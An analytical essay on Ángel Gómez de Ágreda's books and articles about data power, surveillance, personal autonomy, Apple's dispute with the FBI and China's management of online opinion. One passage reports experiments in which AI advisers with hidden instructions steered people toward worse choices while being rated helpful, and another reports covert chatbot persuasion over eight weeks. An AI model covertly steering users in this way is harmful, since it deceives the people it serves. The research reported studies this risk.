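# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda on digital surveillance, data power and personal autonomy

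## The author, his writings and the argument of "Mundo Orwell"

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a Spanish air force colonel, now in the reserve, who writes about cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and geopolitics. In March 2019 Ariel published his book *Mundo Orwell: manual de supervivencia para un mundo hiperconectado* ("Orwell World: a survival manual for a hyperconnected world"). It is about what happens to people's freedom when companies and states gather data on much of what they do. Gómez de Ágreda thinks people are losing that freedom, mostly by giving it up themselves in exchange for convenient services. He has returned to the argument in articles, interviews and talks, and in a later book, *Un mundo falaz* ("A Deceptive World"), which Ariel published in February 2026.

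### Career and writings

He came to the subject through military cyber defence. He headed cooperation at Spain's Joint Cyber Defence Command and represented the country at NATO's cyber defence centre of excellence in Estonia. In Gómez de Ágreda (2019), *Tecnologías digitales y los riesgos de la cibernética en la seguridad nacional*, he writes that states came to understand their digital weakness in 2007, when a flood of bogus traffic shut down the websites of Estonian banks, hospitals and transport services for more than two weeks. By the time he wrote that article, he was running the geopolitical analysis area at the defence ministry and working on a doctorate in engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid.

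He has since finished the doctorate and served as defence attaché in South Korea and Japan. His 2019 biographies do not list the attaché posts, so they probably came after the first book and did not influence it. They may well have influenced what he wrote afterwards. In a later essay he says that recent professional experience persuaded him that deception works differently in each culture, and one of his examples comes from Korean photo studios.

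*Mundo Orwell* appeared on 5 March 2019. His article on digital technologies came out the same year in the Dominican journal *Seguridad, Ciencia y Defensa*. It covers much of the book's ground in a few pages, which makes it a good guide to his thinking at the time. In October 2019 he gave a TEDx talk at Nebrija University in Madrid, *War Within the People* (Gómez, 2019), about an unseen conflict over information in a world where, according to the organisers' summary, companies own our data. The weekly *Alfa y Omega* published an interview with him about the book on 6 February 2020. Fundación Pablo VI, the Catholic foundation whose expert seminar on the digital footprint he had joined, republished it as *La guerra tecnológica es más que una distopía*.

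The most theoretical of these texts, *Microgestión de redes sociales* (Feijóo, Aguado and Gómez, 2021), compares how democracies and authoritarian states handle public opinion, with China as the main case. Gómez de Ágreda wrote it with Claudio Feijóo, a professor of telecommunications engineering in Madrid, and Juan Miguel Aguado, a professor of journalism in Murcia. Feijóo is listed first, and according to a closing note, part of the analysis comes from a book on China that he published that year. It would therefore be wrong to credit Gómez de Ágreda alone with the paper's ideas, even where they read like a continuation of his own.

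Two of Gómez de Ágreda's essays in TELOS, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, are undated. The first, on privacy and publicity, describes the reception of *Mundo Orwell*, so he wrote it after that book came out. The second, *Un mundo falaz*, cites works from 2022, so it dates from that year or later. It shares its title with his book of 25 February 2026, to which other experts also contributed, according to Ariel.

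Ariel reissued *Mundo Orwell* on 29 October 2025, between the two books. In its description of Gómez de Ágreda's *Mundo Orwell* (2025), the publisher mentions no revision, added chapter or new prologue. The new blurb marks the seventy-fifth anniversary of Orwell's death instead of the seventieth anniversary of *1984*, but it repeats the earlier list of topics word for word. It also appears on a catalogue record that still bears the 2019 date of Gómez de Ágreda's *Mundo Orwell*. A blurb cannot prove that the two texts are identical, but this one makes it likely that the 2025 volume contains the argument of 2019, written before the pandemic and before chatbots came into general use.

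### How the book is built

Gómez de Ágreda's *Orwell World* (2019) runs to 432 pages in the publisher's English listing and covers much more than surveillance. The fullest outline of it is in *Mundo Orwell* (Canepa Brandt, 2025), a review named after the book and published in a Chilean military studies journal. Gómez de Ágreda opens with the speed of technical change, which leaves some communities behind and makes everyone else dependent on devices. The first two chapters are about how friendships and work have moved online, and disinformation with them. He then takes up social networks, where constant comparison with others feeds anxiety and advertisers use personal data to tailor persuasive messages to each user. The middle chapters cover the state, security and war, including cyberattacks, propaganda campaigns and weapons that use artificial intelligence. The last chapters are about education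 and the limits that societies should set on machines, and the book ends on a hopeful note.

Canepa Brandt's review is more reliable on the book's plan than on its details. It discusses drones in the current war in Ukraine, but it appeared before the book's reissue, so that passage must be the reviewer's own addition. It also places the phrase "alternative facts" in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, although Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway made it famous in January 2017. It is hard to tell whether that error comes from the reviewer or the book.

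Each chapter of Gómez de Ágreda's *Mundo Orwell* (2019) closes with a short "survival manual" of practical advice on topics such as social networks, manipulation and privacy. According to the summary by Ariel, its publisher, there is little use in being a technophobe or a technophile, because the future has already arrived. People need the intellectual tools to live in it and, with luck, to profit from it, and they have a duty to build something better. The wording is the publisher's, but it agrees with what Gómez de Ágreda told the Fundación Pablo VI. He said that people do not realise how much control others have over their data and so feel safer than they are, a misunderstanding that practical advice may help to correct.

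Advice to individuals has a limit, though, because companies, by his own description, learn about one person by comparing that person with millions of others. A reader who follows every tip at the end of every chapter will reveal less, but a company can still guess the rest from similar people who reveal a great deal. Perhaps for this reason, the book ends, according to Canepa Brandt, with a call for regulation, protection of privacy and cooperation between countries.

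### From data to a narrowed choice

An argument about influence connects these topics. People produce data all day, and companies and states store it and use it to infer what each person is like. They then choose which advertisements, headlines and political messages that person sees. The person forms opinions from this selection and acts on them, feeling that they have decided freely.

The second step in that sequence is profiling, which means inferring someone's traits, habits or likely behaviour from collected data to sort, predict or influence that person. If a phone is at a hospital every Tuesday morning, an observer can infer something about its owner's health, even though the owner never typed anything about it. In TELOS, Gómez de Ágreda distinguishes the data people hand over from the data they reveal through their behaviour, and the second kind makes profiling hard to escape. He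 compares the screen to a microscope, with the user on the slide. Data power is the influence a company or state gains by holding and combining such data.

Companies have a commercial reason to do this. In an attention economy, services compete for users' time and sell access to it, so a free service earns more the longer people stay. Gómez de Ágreda says more forcefully that platforms try to enslave the user's will so that half a dozen corporations can turn their influence into money. His best example is the news. Readers skim headlines on social networks and seldom open the articles, so editors put their effort into headlines that draw clicks. The articles then get thinner, and readers have even less reason to open them.

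The sequence ends with personal autonomy, a person's capacity to form their own judgement, choose by it and answer for the choice. Feijóo and colleagues call it "autonomía decisional" and treat it as what makes someone a citizen and not merely a consumer, but they don't define the term. Gómez de Ágreda addresses responsibility most clearly in the later TELOS essay, where he locates human dignity in the freedom to choose and to take responsibility for the choice.

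Few people would dispute the early steps of Gómez de Ágreda's argument, that companies collect data and select what users see. The argument depends most on its last step, for which he relies on examples and comparisons. He writes that when the physical world contradicts the screen, we doubt our own eyes before we doubt Google. This surely overstates how most people behave. Newspapers and preachers have also always chosen what their audiences would hear, as he acknowledges when he recalls how William Randolph Hearst's papers helped bring on the war that ended Spanish rule in Cuba. He answers that a biased newspaper at least gave its readers one coherent account to share or reject, whereas the networks supply an endless run of disconnected items.

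Gómez de Ágreda opens *Mundo Orwell* with what he calls his theory of points and planes. In TELOS he sums it up by saying that the digital world has each user at its centre, or wherever the networks place them. People with rare interests or unpopular identities can now find company, but users also no longer need to compromise with their neighbours. He uses himself as an example. He recalls that when the book came out, his online world was full of people applauding it, but when he went outside, everyone was reading the novelist Arturo Pérez-Reverte or playing Pokémon Go.

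### Privacy, security and war

In the same essay, Gómez de Ágreda argues that privacy protects autonomy. He describes it as the part of ourselves that we keep to ourselves and that leaves us room to depart from the standard. He gives the example of speed cameras: every driver slows down for one, but if cameras measured average speed along the whole road, nobody would ever speed. In his view, constant surveillance becomes remote control, and people lose their individuality.

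The example of the cautious driver is vivid, but it supports less than Gómez de Ágreda wants. Speeding is illegal and dangerous, and most people are glad when cameras prevent it. The worry about freedom concerns lawful behaviour that is odd, unpopular or embarrassing. He extends his argument to such behaviour, saying that the knowledge of being watched deters anyone who wants to step outside the norm just as it deters a tax cheat. The driving example is not enough to establish that factual claim.

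According to Canepa Brandt's review, Gómez de Ágreda argues in chapters 4 and 5 that governments are building systems of control in the name of security and that these systems undermine fundamental rights. Canepa Brandt presents this as one of the most urgent dilemmas of the day and adds that promises to keep the public safe usually mean restricting some liberties, but names no particular system or law. Such a general claim is easy to accept but hard to apply, because a court-approved wiretap and a camera on every corner both trade some liberty for some safety, yet few people would judge them the same way.

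Gómez de Ágreda's understanding of war partly explains why he, a career officer, makes this complaint. He told the Fundación Pablo VI that war is a clash of wills, so anyone who changes our will, even without violence, can be said to commit an act of war against us. Civilians become the battlefield, and also the weapon whenever they pass on a false story. This is the "war within the people" in the title of his TEDx talk. On this view, a store of personal data is a military weakness as well as a private one, because an enemy who knows what motivates people can influence them. The definition is so wide that it would make a good deal of advertising and most election campaigns warfare, and he concedes that a war of this kind becomes indistinguishable from peace.

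### Orwell's force and Huxley's comfort

George Orwell's *1984*, published in 1949, gave *Mundo Orwell* its title and Gómez de Ágreda a favourite comparison. In the 2019 article, he writes that the state in the novel puts a camera in every room of its citizens' homes, whereas everybody in 2019 carries two high-resolution cameras and makes sure the battery never runs out. The parallel is loose. Orwell's telescreens watch mainly members of the ruling Party, and most of the proles, the poor majority, do not have one. A phone's camera is usually sending nothing to anyone, and a company learns far more from location, searches and purchases. The detail about the battery is more memorable, because people choose to keep their phones charged, while the telescreens needed no such care from the people they watched.

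That detail comes from a different novel, Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which the rulers hardly need to threaten anyone. Trujillo González (2009), comparing the two books, notes that Huxley's rulers control the population through genetic selection and a happiness drug called soma. Orwell's Party relies on surveillance, fear and eventually torture. Feijóo and colleagues draw the same contrast in a footnote, writing that control in Huxley's model reaches into everyday life through the appeal of convenience, without the force that Orwell imagined. They think China's management of opinion needs both convenience and force, because coercion would not last without a public that has come to value goods, safety and pleasant experiences above deciding for itself.

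Their reading of Orwell is more doubtful. They argue that authoritarian governments lack the open debate through which a democracy learns what its people think, so they keep large security services partly to find out, and that Big Brother rests on the same logic. But the Party in *1984* shows little interest in learning from anybody. O'Brien, one of its officials, explains that it wants power for its own sake, and it watches people to break them.

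The two novels show different threats to autonomy. Orwell's hero, Winston Smith, knows what he thinks for most of the story and hides it in a diary. Force stops him from acting on his judgement and destroys that judgement only at the end. Huxley's contented citizens have nothing to hide, because their conditioning began before they were born. Despite the title of his book, Gómez de Ágreda mostly accuses platforms of this second kind of control. That is harder to prove, since a person who takes the convenient option may simply want it. Both novels also contain some of each kind of control. Orwell's proles have beer, football and a lottery to keep them quiet, while Huxley's state has riot police who spray soma, and islands to which it exiles people who think too much.

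## Why people give companies their data, and what he says they lose

In his 2019 article, Gómez de Ágreda tries to explain why people so readily hand their data to platforms when nobody forces them to. He begins by writing that people consist of data in the digital world, just as flesh and bone give them their shape in the physical one. An email account or a user profile is therefore part of its owner. A few months later, he told the Fundación Pablo VI that people give their data away as if the data were not an integral part of their digital selves.

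This cannot be quite literal. A person who loses a hand no longer has it, but when a company copies someone's location history, that person still has everything they had before, and the company knows more about them. The image still matters for the rest of the argument. In their summary of Gómez de Ágreda's TEDx talk, the organisers speak of companies that own our data. People may generally sell what they own at whatever price they like, but hardly any country lets them sell a kidney. So if data resemble the body rather than property, a bad bargain is suspect even when both sides are happy with it. Gómez de Ágreda writes as though data resembled the body, but he doesn't argue that they do.

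### A bargain for convenience

The article invokes Rousseau's social contract in discussing the old debate about freedom and security, in which citizens give up some freedom in return for the state's protection. Gómez de Ágreda thinks that users of digital services have lost both. In exchange they get comfort, immediacy and services that look free, which they did not know they needed until a few months earlier. They lose freedom because databases now hold almost total knowledge of their lives, and whoever has that knowledge can shape their choices. They lose security because the internet's builders always put ease of use first, and a company will tend to design for its own profit before its users' safety.

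One reason he gives for people accepting such terms is dependence. He writes that these technologies owe a good deal to sociological research and create a need like that for drugs, tobacco or alcohol. People check for their phones when they leave the house, as smokers check for cigarettes. He also compares the phone to the cameras in Orwell's novel, and phone owners, like smokers, pay for the thing that harms them. Another reason he gives is vanity. He says people use the camera mainly on themselves and will travel to the ends of the earth for a close-up of their own face in front of a monument.

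His other explanation, given in his interview with the Fundación Pablo VI, is that people lack awareness. This is hard to reconcile with the article, where he says that people know their safety and freedom are at stake and still cling to their phones like a castaway to a plank. In the interview he also accused people of valuing comfort above security or freedom every day, which sounds like a choice.

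The difference matters because an addict, an uninformed user and a satisfied customer all hand over the same data. The satisfied customer has made a considered choice and can answer for it, so it is hard to see what autonomy they have lost by the exchange itself. One sentence in the article could reconcile the two accounts. It implies that people know companies trade in data but don't realise that they themselves are the data. That may well be right, but it is also convenient for him, because he could say that anyone who understood the warning and kept the phone anyway hadn't really understood it.

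### What people know when they agree

The article includes one piece of evidence, a set of terms of use in which customers signed over their "immortal soul". The British games retailer GameStation used these terms as an April Fools' Day prank in 2010. Gómez de Ágreda calls it part joke and part proof that nobody pays attention to such documents, which he thinks companies deliberately make tedious and obscure.

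Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch used much the same joke in an experiment, described in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. About three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by using a quick-join button. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. In all, 93 per cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed the clauses that let NameDrop pass their data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and take their first-born child as payment.

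This is good evidence that people don't know the details of what they accept, but it doesn't show whether they would refuse if they did. Students helping with a university study may also take less care than they would when dealing with their own bank.

In an older experiment, all the participants chose between the same two options and knew what each involved. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave gift cards to shoppers at an American mall. A $10 card kept purchases anonymous, while a $12 card linked them to the shopper's name. About 52 per cent of the shoppers given the anonymous card kept it when they could swap it for the $12 one. Fewer than 10 per cent of those given the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

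So the shoppers' choices depended heavily on which card they already held. This supports Gómez de Ágreda more than the tobacco comparison does. Phones and apps usually come with data collection switched on, and if people tend to keep whatever they start with, leaving it on is poor evidence that they weighed privacy against convenience and preferred convenience. But the same results count against his gloomier remarks, because about half the people who started with privacy refused to sell it. The stakes were also tiny, two dollars against a record of what somebody bought with one card. Nobody in either experiment was using a service they depended on, so neither result bears on whether phones are addictive.

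### From a profile to an opinion

The headline of Fundación Pablo VI's *Ángel Gómez de Ágreda*, a report on a forum about the surveilled society, quotes him as saying that platforms come to know us better than we know ourselves. In one sense this is obviously true, since a phone company has a better record of where its customers were on a given Tuesday in March than most of them could produce from memory. It doesn't follow that the company knows better than they do what they would want after thinking it over, which it would need to know to take over their decisions.

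A company can choose what each user sees. Gómez de Ágreda told the Fundación Pablo VI that audiences are now so finely divided that they have lost the ability to debate and even a common language.

Gómez de Ágreda complains that users no longer need to compromise with their neighbours. According to the article, they can share a single idea with a stranger without accepting the stranger's other beliefs, and find different people for every other idea. He thinks democracy suffers because it is inconceivable without the capacity to choose, and because freedom depends on access to the truth. He says he means "some kind of truth" and doesn't go into the philosophical question of which kind.

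That leaves the step vaguer than it should be. Citizens of democracies have always disagreed about facts, and a whole country can share a false belief. His argument probably needs only the narrower condition that people can discover when someone has misled them and that they hear the arguments their opponents hear. A feed built from a profile could interfere with both. It would take experiments to find out whether it also gives the company much power over what people think.

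Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested the part of this argument that concerns personalisation. They compared four kinds of persuasive AI with a control condition, and all four changed people's attitudes and moved support towards candidates who shared the views in the messages. But the researchers found no evidence that tailoring a message to the recipient, or letting the recipient discuss it with the AI, had much more effect than a single generic message. This counts against Gómez de Ágreda's argument, because it suggests that a company with no data about its audience could persuade nearly as well as one with a great deal. The study doesn't rule out a small advantage from personalisation, which could still be worth money to an advertiser with millions of customers. Researchers also can't draw on the years of searches, purchases and movements that he has in mind.

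More intimate data may work better. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot argued against the views of 24 people wearing a headset that could measure their heart rate and pupil size. The experimenter didn't tell them that the chatbot would read these signals until just before the third of four conversations. People can't easily hide a quickening pulse, so this is close to the microscope that Gómez de Ágreda describes. But 24 people recruited through a university are too few to establish anything but a very large effect.

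Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, attribute AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the larger amount of information it brings into a conversation. When they followed up with participants in September 2026, the AI's effect in two of their studies had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In a further study, on donations to Save the Children, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision roughly four and a half months later.

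Gómez de Ágreda could fairly object that a platform keeps talking to people instead of leaving them alone for months after one conversation, and that these participants knew someone was arguing with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Gómez de Ágreda worries mostly about manipulation.

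### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the situation he fears. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but afterwards had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

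The eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument outside a study.

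This result counts against a theory in which constant, unnoticed influence bends the will, but the experiment didn't test profiling. The hidden chatbot needed one fact about each person, their prior view on the policy, and no group used a chatbot with a fuller profile for comparison. It also addressed the policy only when the topic arose, and participants presumably went on getting news and opinions from everywhere else, whereas the platforms in Gómez de Ágreda's account choose much of what a person sees. A shift of one point could decide a close election if a company pushed every user in the same direction, but an experiment on a single policy can't show that a company could do that across a whole campaign.

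His best reply would be to drop the claim that platforms argue people out of their convictions. People usually go to a platform because they haven't decided something, and whoever answers them can influence the decision without overcoming a settled opinion. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues studied a similar situation in an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people considered everyday problems such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four possible answers, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The participants rated the answers before and after consulting an AI adviser.

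One adviser was neutral. The other two had secret instructions to promote a worse answer, and one of them also used established techniques of influence. The two dishonest advisers raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior answer roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. Most people noticed nothing wrong. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the financial problems, 87 and 79 per cent of participants called the two dishonest advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser.

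These people were steered and felt helped, much as Gómez de Ágreda says platform users are. The choices were hypothetical, and people might look harder at a fitness tracker if it were real and they were spending their own money. A bigger difficulty for him is that the advisers' power came from a hidden aim and the user's trust rather than from personal data. He would have to say that data matter earlier, because the company uses them to keep people attached to the service and to learn which decisions they are about to make. That is plausible, but it changes the argument, because a company that deleted every profile would keep much of this power as long as people kept asking it what to do.

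### Google's space station and the East India companies

Gómez de Ágreda likens Google to a space station, or a base on Mars, that a company designed and people then moved into. The comparison fits this kind of power better than Orwell's cameras do. The country where the company pays its taxes still imposes some legal limits, but otherwise the residents live under the "physical" laws that the company built into the station.

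Calling them physical means that nobody can disobey them. A driver can break a speed limit and contest the fine, but a user cannot choose an option that the designer left out or read a page that the search engine never lists. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig argued something similar in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), where he treated software as a form of regulation alongside law. The comparison with a space station exaggerates how trapped people are, since anyone who steps outside the station dies, while a Google user can open another search engine in seconds, though leaving a social network that all one's friends use is harder. It also understates the power of platforms, which can change their rules overnight and for one user at a time, whereas gravity is the same for everyone on the station.

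Gómez de Ágreda calls the main change "disintermediation", meaning that news now reaches the public, and money reaches customers, without going through the institutions that used to stand between them. It would be more accurate to say that new intermediaries have replaced the old ones, and he told the Fundación Pablo VI himself that platforms intermediate between people and information. Either way, the state loses its position. He traces the modern state to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and says it rests on a monopoly of force, which lets a government protect and coerce the people inside its borders. He argues that this arrangement breaks down when people live much of their lives in a space without those borders and large corporations compete with governments to guarantee privacy or freedom.

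In 2016 he and Margarita Robles Carrillo wrote a paper on one case of competition between state and company, Apple's refusal to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple was defending its customers' privacy against a government, so users do not always lose when a state loses to a company.

Gómez de Ágreda thinks the digital oligopolies differ from earlier powerful companies because they operate worldwide, and he concludes that their power is beyond the reach of national governments. Companies had the power of states long before them. The Dutch and British East India companies were as strong as most countries of their time, or stronger, in economic and even military terms. But he says that they, like Standard Oil and Bell, remained national companies, and the state where each had its seat could regulate it.

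The power of these companies escapes most governments, but his own article gives a reason to doubt that it escapes the American one. He rejects the popular idea that cyberspace is a global commons, because all of its infrastructure belongs to somebody and falls under some state's jurisdiction. Google is based in the United States, and in August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The ruling applied the 1890 law that the US government had used to break up Standard Oil.

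That may be enough to worry a Spanish officer. In the interview he describes Europe as marginal, a continent that supplies talent and rules to everyone else while foreign powers have cannibalised its industry. In the article he notes that Estonia responded to the 2007 cyberattack by storing copies of its critical state data abroad, which leaves it relying on its allies to stay friendly.

On this reading, the East India comparison fits better than he suggests. Parliament could regulate the British company, but for a long time that did little for the people of Bengal, who were taxed by the company and had no say in London. A Spanish user of Google can't vote in American elections either, though the European Union, unlike Bengal, can fine Google and has fined it billions of euros.

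## Surveillance by states and the case of China

In their 2016 paper *Tecnología y Derecho: el FBI contra Apple*, Gómez de Ágreda and Margarita Robles Carrillo found Apple's arguments more convincing than the FBI's. He was then a lieutenant colonel in Spain's Joint Cyber Defence Command, and she taught law at the University of Granada. García Teodoro, Rodríguez Gómez and López Muñoz (2016) published the paper in *Actas de las segundas Jornadas Nacionales de Investigación en Ciberseguridad*, the proceedings of a Spanish cybersecurity conference.

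### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015 a married couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. The phone could erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes and impose delays of up to an hour between attempts. A court ordered Apple to write software that would remove both obstacles. The FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in a few minutes.

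Gómez de Ágreda and Robles Carrillo doubted that the phone held much, because Farook had destroyed his other phones before the attack and had presumably kept anything incriminating on those. They gave more weight to the suspicion that the FBI wanted a legal precedent. Apple had reportedly asked the agency to make its request privately, but the agency had insisted on making it publicly.

Their main objection was that the precedent would harm people outside the United States. If Apple opened a phone for one government, others would ask for the same and could shut the company out of their markets if it refused. Campaigners in repressive countries would lose the confidentiality they depend on, so protecting some people's collective security would mean sacrificing other people's most basic freedom. They also thought it misleading to describe the dispute as one between privacy and security, because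 a locked phone also protects its owner's security. In their view, the FBI was setting the state's security against that of individuals.

No court settled the matter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reports on its case page *Apple Challenges FBI* that the FBI announced in March 2016 that a third party had shown it how to unlock the phone, and asked the court to drop the order. Gómez de Ágreda and Robles Carrillo thought the country had lost an excellent chance to debate how much power the state should have over private citizens. Public opinion might have been against Apple in that debate. In a Pew survey they cite, 51 per cent of Americans wanted the company to unlock the phone and 38 per cent supported its refusal.

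Later events weaken the argument about precedent, because China didn't need an American one. In 2018, to comply with Chinese law, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data, and the keys to it, to servers in China run by a state-owned company. That better fits another worry in the paper, that each state would insist on keeping its citizens' data on its own territory. By 2020 Gómez de Ágreda was telling the Fundación Pablo VI that every country wanted to extend its sovereignty to digital space.

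Democracies also seek access to private data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple had been able to argue with the FBI in public, but British law forbade it even to confirm that the order existed.

### Legitimacy before and after the fact

In February 2021, Gómez de Ágreda wrote an article with Claudio Feijóo and Juan Miguel Aguado about China, a state that companies find much harder to refuse. China had brought its first wave of Covid under control while Europeans were still living under severe restrictions, and some people in the West had begun to wonder whether authoritarian governments handled crises better.

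Feijóo and colleagues reply by asking what entitles a government to rule. In their terms, elections give democratic leaders "legitimidad de partida", or legitimacy before the fact, which the leaders keep even when they decide badly. An authoritarian government has to earn "legitimidad de salida" afterwards by delivering what people want. This legitimacy is weaker because the government must keep renewing it with results, or with a convincing story about results.

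Order in a democracy therefore comes from people's trust in the system, they write, while in an authoritarian state people trust the system because there is order. They compare democracy to riding a bicycle, where opposing forces keep the rider upright as long as the bicycle is moving. An authoritarian system is more rigid, and a crack could bring it down. A democratic government that fails badly loses the next election, but in China such a failure might end the whole regime, as it did for dynasties when a disaster showed that they had forfeited the "mandate of heaven".

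Less than two years later, events in China came close to testing this. The government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, after protests in several cities and with little preparation. Researchers writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023 estimated about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months. The government had failed badly to deliver on a promise, yet the Party remained firmly in power. Either its legitimacy depends less on results than the article assumes, or force and control of the news can make up for much lost trust.

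The contrast also oversimplifies the democratic side. South Korea and Taiwan, both democracies, did as well as almost any country in the first year of the pandemic. South Korean health officials traced infections with card payments and phone locations, a method about as intrusive as anything Europeans admired or feared in China.

### Whether data can replace open debate

The article's practical case for democracy comes from *Pursuing Cognitive Democracy* (2015), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. No single person or office knows enough to solve a complicated social problem, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people who see different parts of the problem and disagree. Open argument brings that knowledge together. Democracies make many mistakes, but their citizens can point them out. People in an authoritarian state risk punishment for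 doing so, and over time their rulers tend to make worse decisions because they hear less.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari challenged this kind of confidence in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He argued that twentieth-century dictatorships did badly partly because nobody could process all the information they had centralised. Machine learning may remove that handicap, because it generally works better when one organisation holds more data. A government could then find out what people want and what they will put up with without letting them argue about it.

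Feijóo and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government may learn from data what society needs and tolerates, and may use it to manipulate what people want at least as well as democracies do. But they say that algorithms cannot yet make the complex decisions involved in reading and reshaping public opinion, so the Chinese authorities need a growing number of human censors. This was a reasonable answer in 2021, but it depends on a technical limit, and software has since become far better at reading and writing text.

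Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace had already given a better answer in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They argued that a government's software learns from what people say and do, but people who fear the government change their words and behaviour. A system trained on censored conversations will therefore reflect the opinions that censorship produced. More computing power doesn't solve that problem, although a government can still learn a good deal from behaviour that people have no reason to disguise, such as what they buy or how they travel.

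### Tolerance, censorship and manufactured support

The article describes the Chinese method as micro-management of opinion, in which the authorities monitor, censor and steer online debate case by case. Barba (2025), in *El internet y las redes sociales en China*, interviewed the sociologist Guobin Yang, who dates China's connection to the internet to 1994 and says that university discussion boards began closing to the public in 2005. Feijóo and colleagues think that some of the early openness survives. For a short time people can discuss a sensitive subject, at some risk and with a good deal of self-censorship, while the authorities listen. Censors then remove whatever might disturb what officials began in 2020 to call "social peace". Where necessary, automated and semi-official accounts fill the gap with nationalist and pro-Party messages.

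In October 2019 Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, posted a message in support of the Hong Kong protesters. The Chinese authorities at first let nationalist anger spread, and companies there cancelled sponsorships and broadcasts. When the anger began to threaten this business and others like it, the censors suppressed the subject, restraining the government's own supporters.

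People in China briefly used Clubhouse, an American app for live conversation, to talk with foreigners about the repression in Xinjiang and the national security law in Hong Kong, until the authorities blocked it. The article, which appeared less than three weeks after the case began, concludes that one cannot manage what one cannot control.

Neither case follows all three steps in order, and the authors overstate the coordination when they call the sequence perfectly orchestrated. Clubhouse would have been briefly open whether censors were patiently listening or were slow to notice it.

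As a third example, the article says that censors removed all mention of a Peking University academic's statement that China had earned the equivalent of two thirds of its GDP from the global fight against Covid. The figure cannot be right, since all of China's exports in 2020 came to less than a fifth of GDP. Censors might have deleted the statement simply because it was embarrassing.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts provide better evidence. In 2013 they compared posts on Chinese sites before and after censorship, and found that the censors left much harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. In 2017 they estimated that the government was fabricating about 448 million social media comments a year, which mainly praised China or changed the subject. They thought government employees wrote most of them. This supports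 the article's account of tolerated criticism and manufactured support, although the "army of bots" it describes seems to have been mostly these employees.

### Consumers and citizens

Feijóo and colleagues think the system depends on the public preferring comfort to deciding for itself, which the article calls "induced meekness". According to the article, Chinese state capitalism deals with consumers, whereas democratic politics needs citizens. Like consumers, citizens want a service that works, but they also want a say in who runs it, which requires personal autonomy.

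Gómez de Ágreda and his co-authors argue that people in the West who judge their own government only by its results are already using the Chinese standard, and may decide that elections are a slow way to get good service. They suspect that this explains why some Europeans envied Asia's handling of the pandemic.

Leaders of democracies may also be tempted to steer public opinion, either directly or by letting commercial platforms do it. Authoritarian governments already have the advantage of planning without an election every few years, while democracies benefit from critics who can tell them when they are wrong. A democracy that silences its critics gives up this benefit and gets little in return. This is the article's best argument, because it should persuade even a politician who cares only about results. However, it applies less to a government that collects data for a narrow purpose and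 lets people complain about it, as South Korea did, than to one that manages debate.

The article draws too firm a line between consumers and citizens. In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings and travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. They were acting as citizens over a complaint they had as consumers. Officials there turned the Covid health codes on 1,317 depositors' phones red, which stopped the depositors from moving around. The state had collected this data for public health, and the officials used it to prevent a protest, which is a clearer example of data power than any in the article. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

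### The social credit system

The article has one sentence on the social credit system, China's set of records, blacklists and rewards meant to make businesses, officials and individuals comply with rules. According to the article, trust in China always comes from above, from heaven or from the Party, which is why a social credit system makes so much sense there. Gómez de Ágreda doesn't mention the system in his interview with the Fundación Pablo VI, nor does Canepa Brandt in reviewing the book. It would be unfair to attribute to him the popular Western belief that the Chinese state gives every citizen a score.

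China has no national score for individuals. The central government published its plan for a social credit system in 2014 and meant to have it in place by 2020, but Reyes Vásquez, Fernández Tapia and Valencia López (2025), in *Sistema de Crédito Social Digital de China*, say that it still operates locally. According to their article, 43 city governments were running pilot schemes by 2018, and these were compulsory for all residents. Some gave people points or grades. Rongcheng, in Shandong, graded its residents from AAA to D and put up posters of those with the best ratings. In December 2020 the central government told officials to stop punishing people under the system without a legal basis. Its March 2025 guidelines call for more unified credit records but don't introduce a personal score.

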